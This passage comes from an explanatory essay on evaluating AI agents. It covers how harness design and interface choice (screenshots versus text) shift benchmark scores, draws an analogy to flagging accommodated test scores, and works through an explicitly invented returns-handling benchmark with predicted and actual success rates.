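A harness that suited older models may handicap newer ones. In an account published by Anthropic of building a harness for long programming jobs, an engineer argues that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to wrap up early when it believed it was running out of room for more text, so the harness stopped it from time to time and passed the work to a fresh agent. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this habit, so the engineer removed the restarts.

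The engineer first tried to simplify the harness by cutting many components at once, but performance fell and it was hard to tell which ones had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better.

Even this method can miss components that do the same job. If an agent has both a notes file and automatic summaries, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both could ruin its performance. Evaluators who retest a benchmark's harness should therefore try removing some components together. They should also run a few older models in both the old and new versions of the harness, much as NAEP linked its tablet scores to its paper ones. Otherwise they can't tell how much of a rise in scores comes from the new model.

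### Labelling the score

Testing organizations once flagged scores earned with an accommodation to warn people that the scores might not carry over. Education Next's *Unflagged SATs* reports that disability advocates celebrated when the College Board announced in 2002 that it would stop flagging SAT scores. One of them compared the flag to a scarlet letter.

US disability law now restricts flagging the scores of test-takers who received disability-related accommodations. Corada's *How Should Testing Entities Report Test Scores for Test-Takers Receiving Disability-Related Accommodations?* reproduces guidance that prohibits flagging policies that keep people with disabilities from competing fairly for education and jobs. Lovett calls flagging a "problematic" solution because the mark that warns that a score may not generalize also reveals that the test-taker has a disability.

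Evaluators can label a model's scores freely because a model has no medical privacy to protect. They should label both the screenshot score and the text score. Labeling only the text score would imply that screenshots are the normal condition and text is a concession, but the opposite is true for an agent that will work through commands.

### A worked example

ReturnDesk is an invented benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent handles returned goods for an online shop. A typical task takes 40 actions. The agent has to find the order, apply the refund rules, record any damage, refund the right amount and put the item back in stock.

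The makers first write down the claim they want a score to support, which is that an agent can complete a return without help. The target skills are planning, remembering what it has already done, and noticing and repairing mistakes. The access skills are reading the screen and using the controls. Judging damage from a photograph could be either, but the makers treat it as an access skill, so they put a written damage grade beside every photograph in both versions of the test.

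The evaluation's makers choose two interfaces. One gives the agent screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The other gives it the text of the visible page, with the name and state of each control, and lets it click controls by name. The makers reject direct access to the shop's database because the agent could use queries to look up some of what it would otherwise have to remember.

To check that both versions carry the same information, a colleague answers 100 questions about the shop's records, half from screenshots and half from text. The colleague finds that the text includes orders too far down the page to show on the screen. The text also leaves out that some returns are late, which the screen shows only by colouring them red. After the makers fix both problems, the colleague completes 20 tasks through each interface to check that no button is missing.

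Two agents then attempt all 200 tasks both ways, with the same instructions, notes and step limit. The makers also test perception and control separately. In *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, Avrin recommends testing robots on whole tasks and testing their components individually, since components that work well alone may work badly together.

Each agent gets 10,000 single-step trials, in which it reads one value from a screenshot or clicks one control. One run of the benchmark has only about 8,000 steps, but a smaller test would be too imprecise. Before looking at the text scores, the makers predict them by dividing each screenshot score by the agent's chance of getting 40 steps right in a row.

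| | Agent M | Agent N |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot score | 42% | 38% |
| Single-step trials correct | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Chance of 40 correct steps in a row | 55% | 92% |
| Predicted text score | 77% | 41% |
| Actual text score | 71% | 41% |

Chance errors in the trials alone could put the prediction for Agent M anywhere from about 70% to 85%, so its actual score of 71% fits. Agent M's interface handicap is about 29 points and Agent N's is about 3. Agent N still fails 59% of the tasks with text, which points to an agency deficit if it can read the text properly. The makers check this with a few hundred simple questions about the text pages.

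They publish both scores, each labelled with its interface, along with the results of the single-step trials and the share of runs that ended normally. They also describe the harness, using the eight components that Gertler and colleagues propose:

| Component | Entry for ReturnDesk |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | One agent, one action per turn, at most 80 actions |
| Context and memory | Full history, summarized when it gets too long; a notes file that the agent writes |
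| Tool and action interfaces | Screenshots with mouse and keyboard, or visible text with named controls |
| Operational knowledge | Two pages of refund rules, with no advice about the program |
| Sandboxing | A copy of the shop's program with no internet access |
| Permission model | The agent may take any action, including refunds, without approval |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | No checks during a run; complete logs; a program compares the final records with the correct ones |
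| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Up to three retries if a page fails to load; the shop's clock stops while the agent thinks |

The description also gives the exact versions of the model and the harness. Gertler and colleagues would add a record of any changes during a run, because some agents can edit their own tools and instructions.

A shop that plans to run Agent M through its ordinary screen can expect a success rate of about 42%. If it is considering paying for a text interface, it can use the 71% as a rough estimate of the success rate it would get. It would gain almost nothing by buying the same interface for Agent N.
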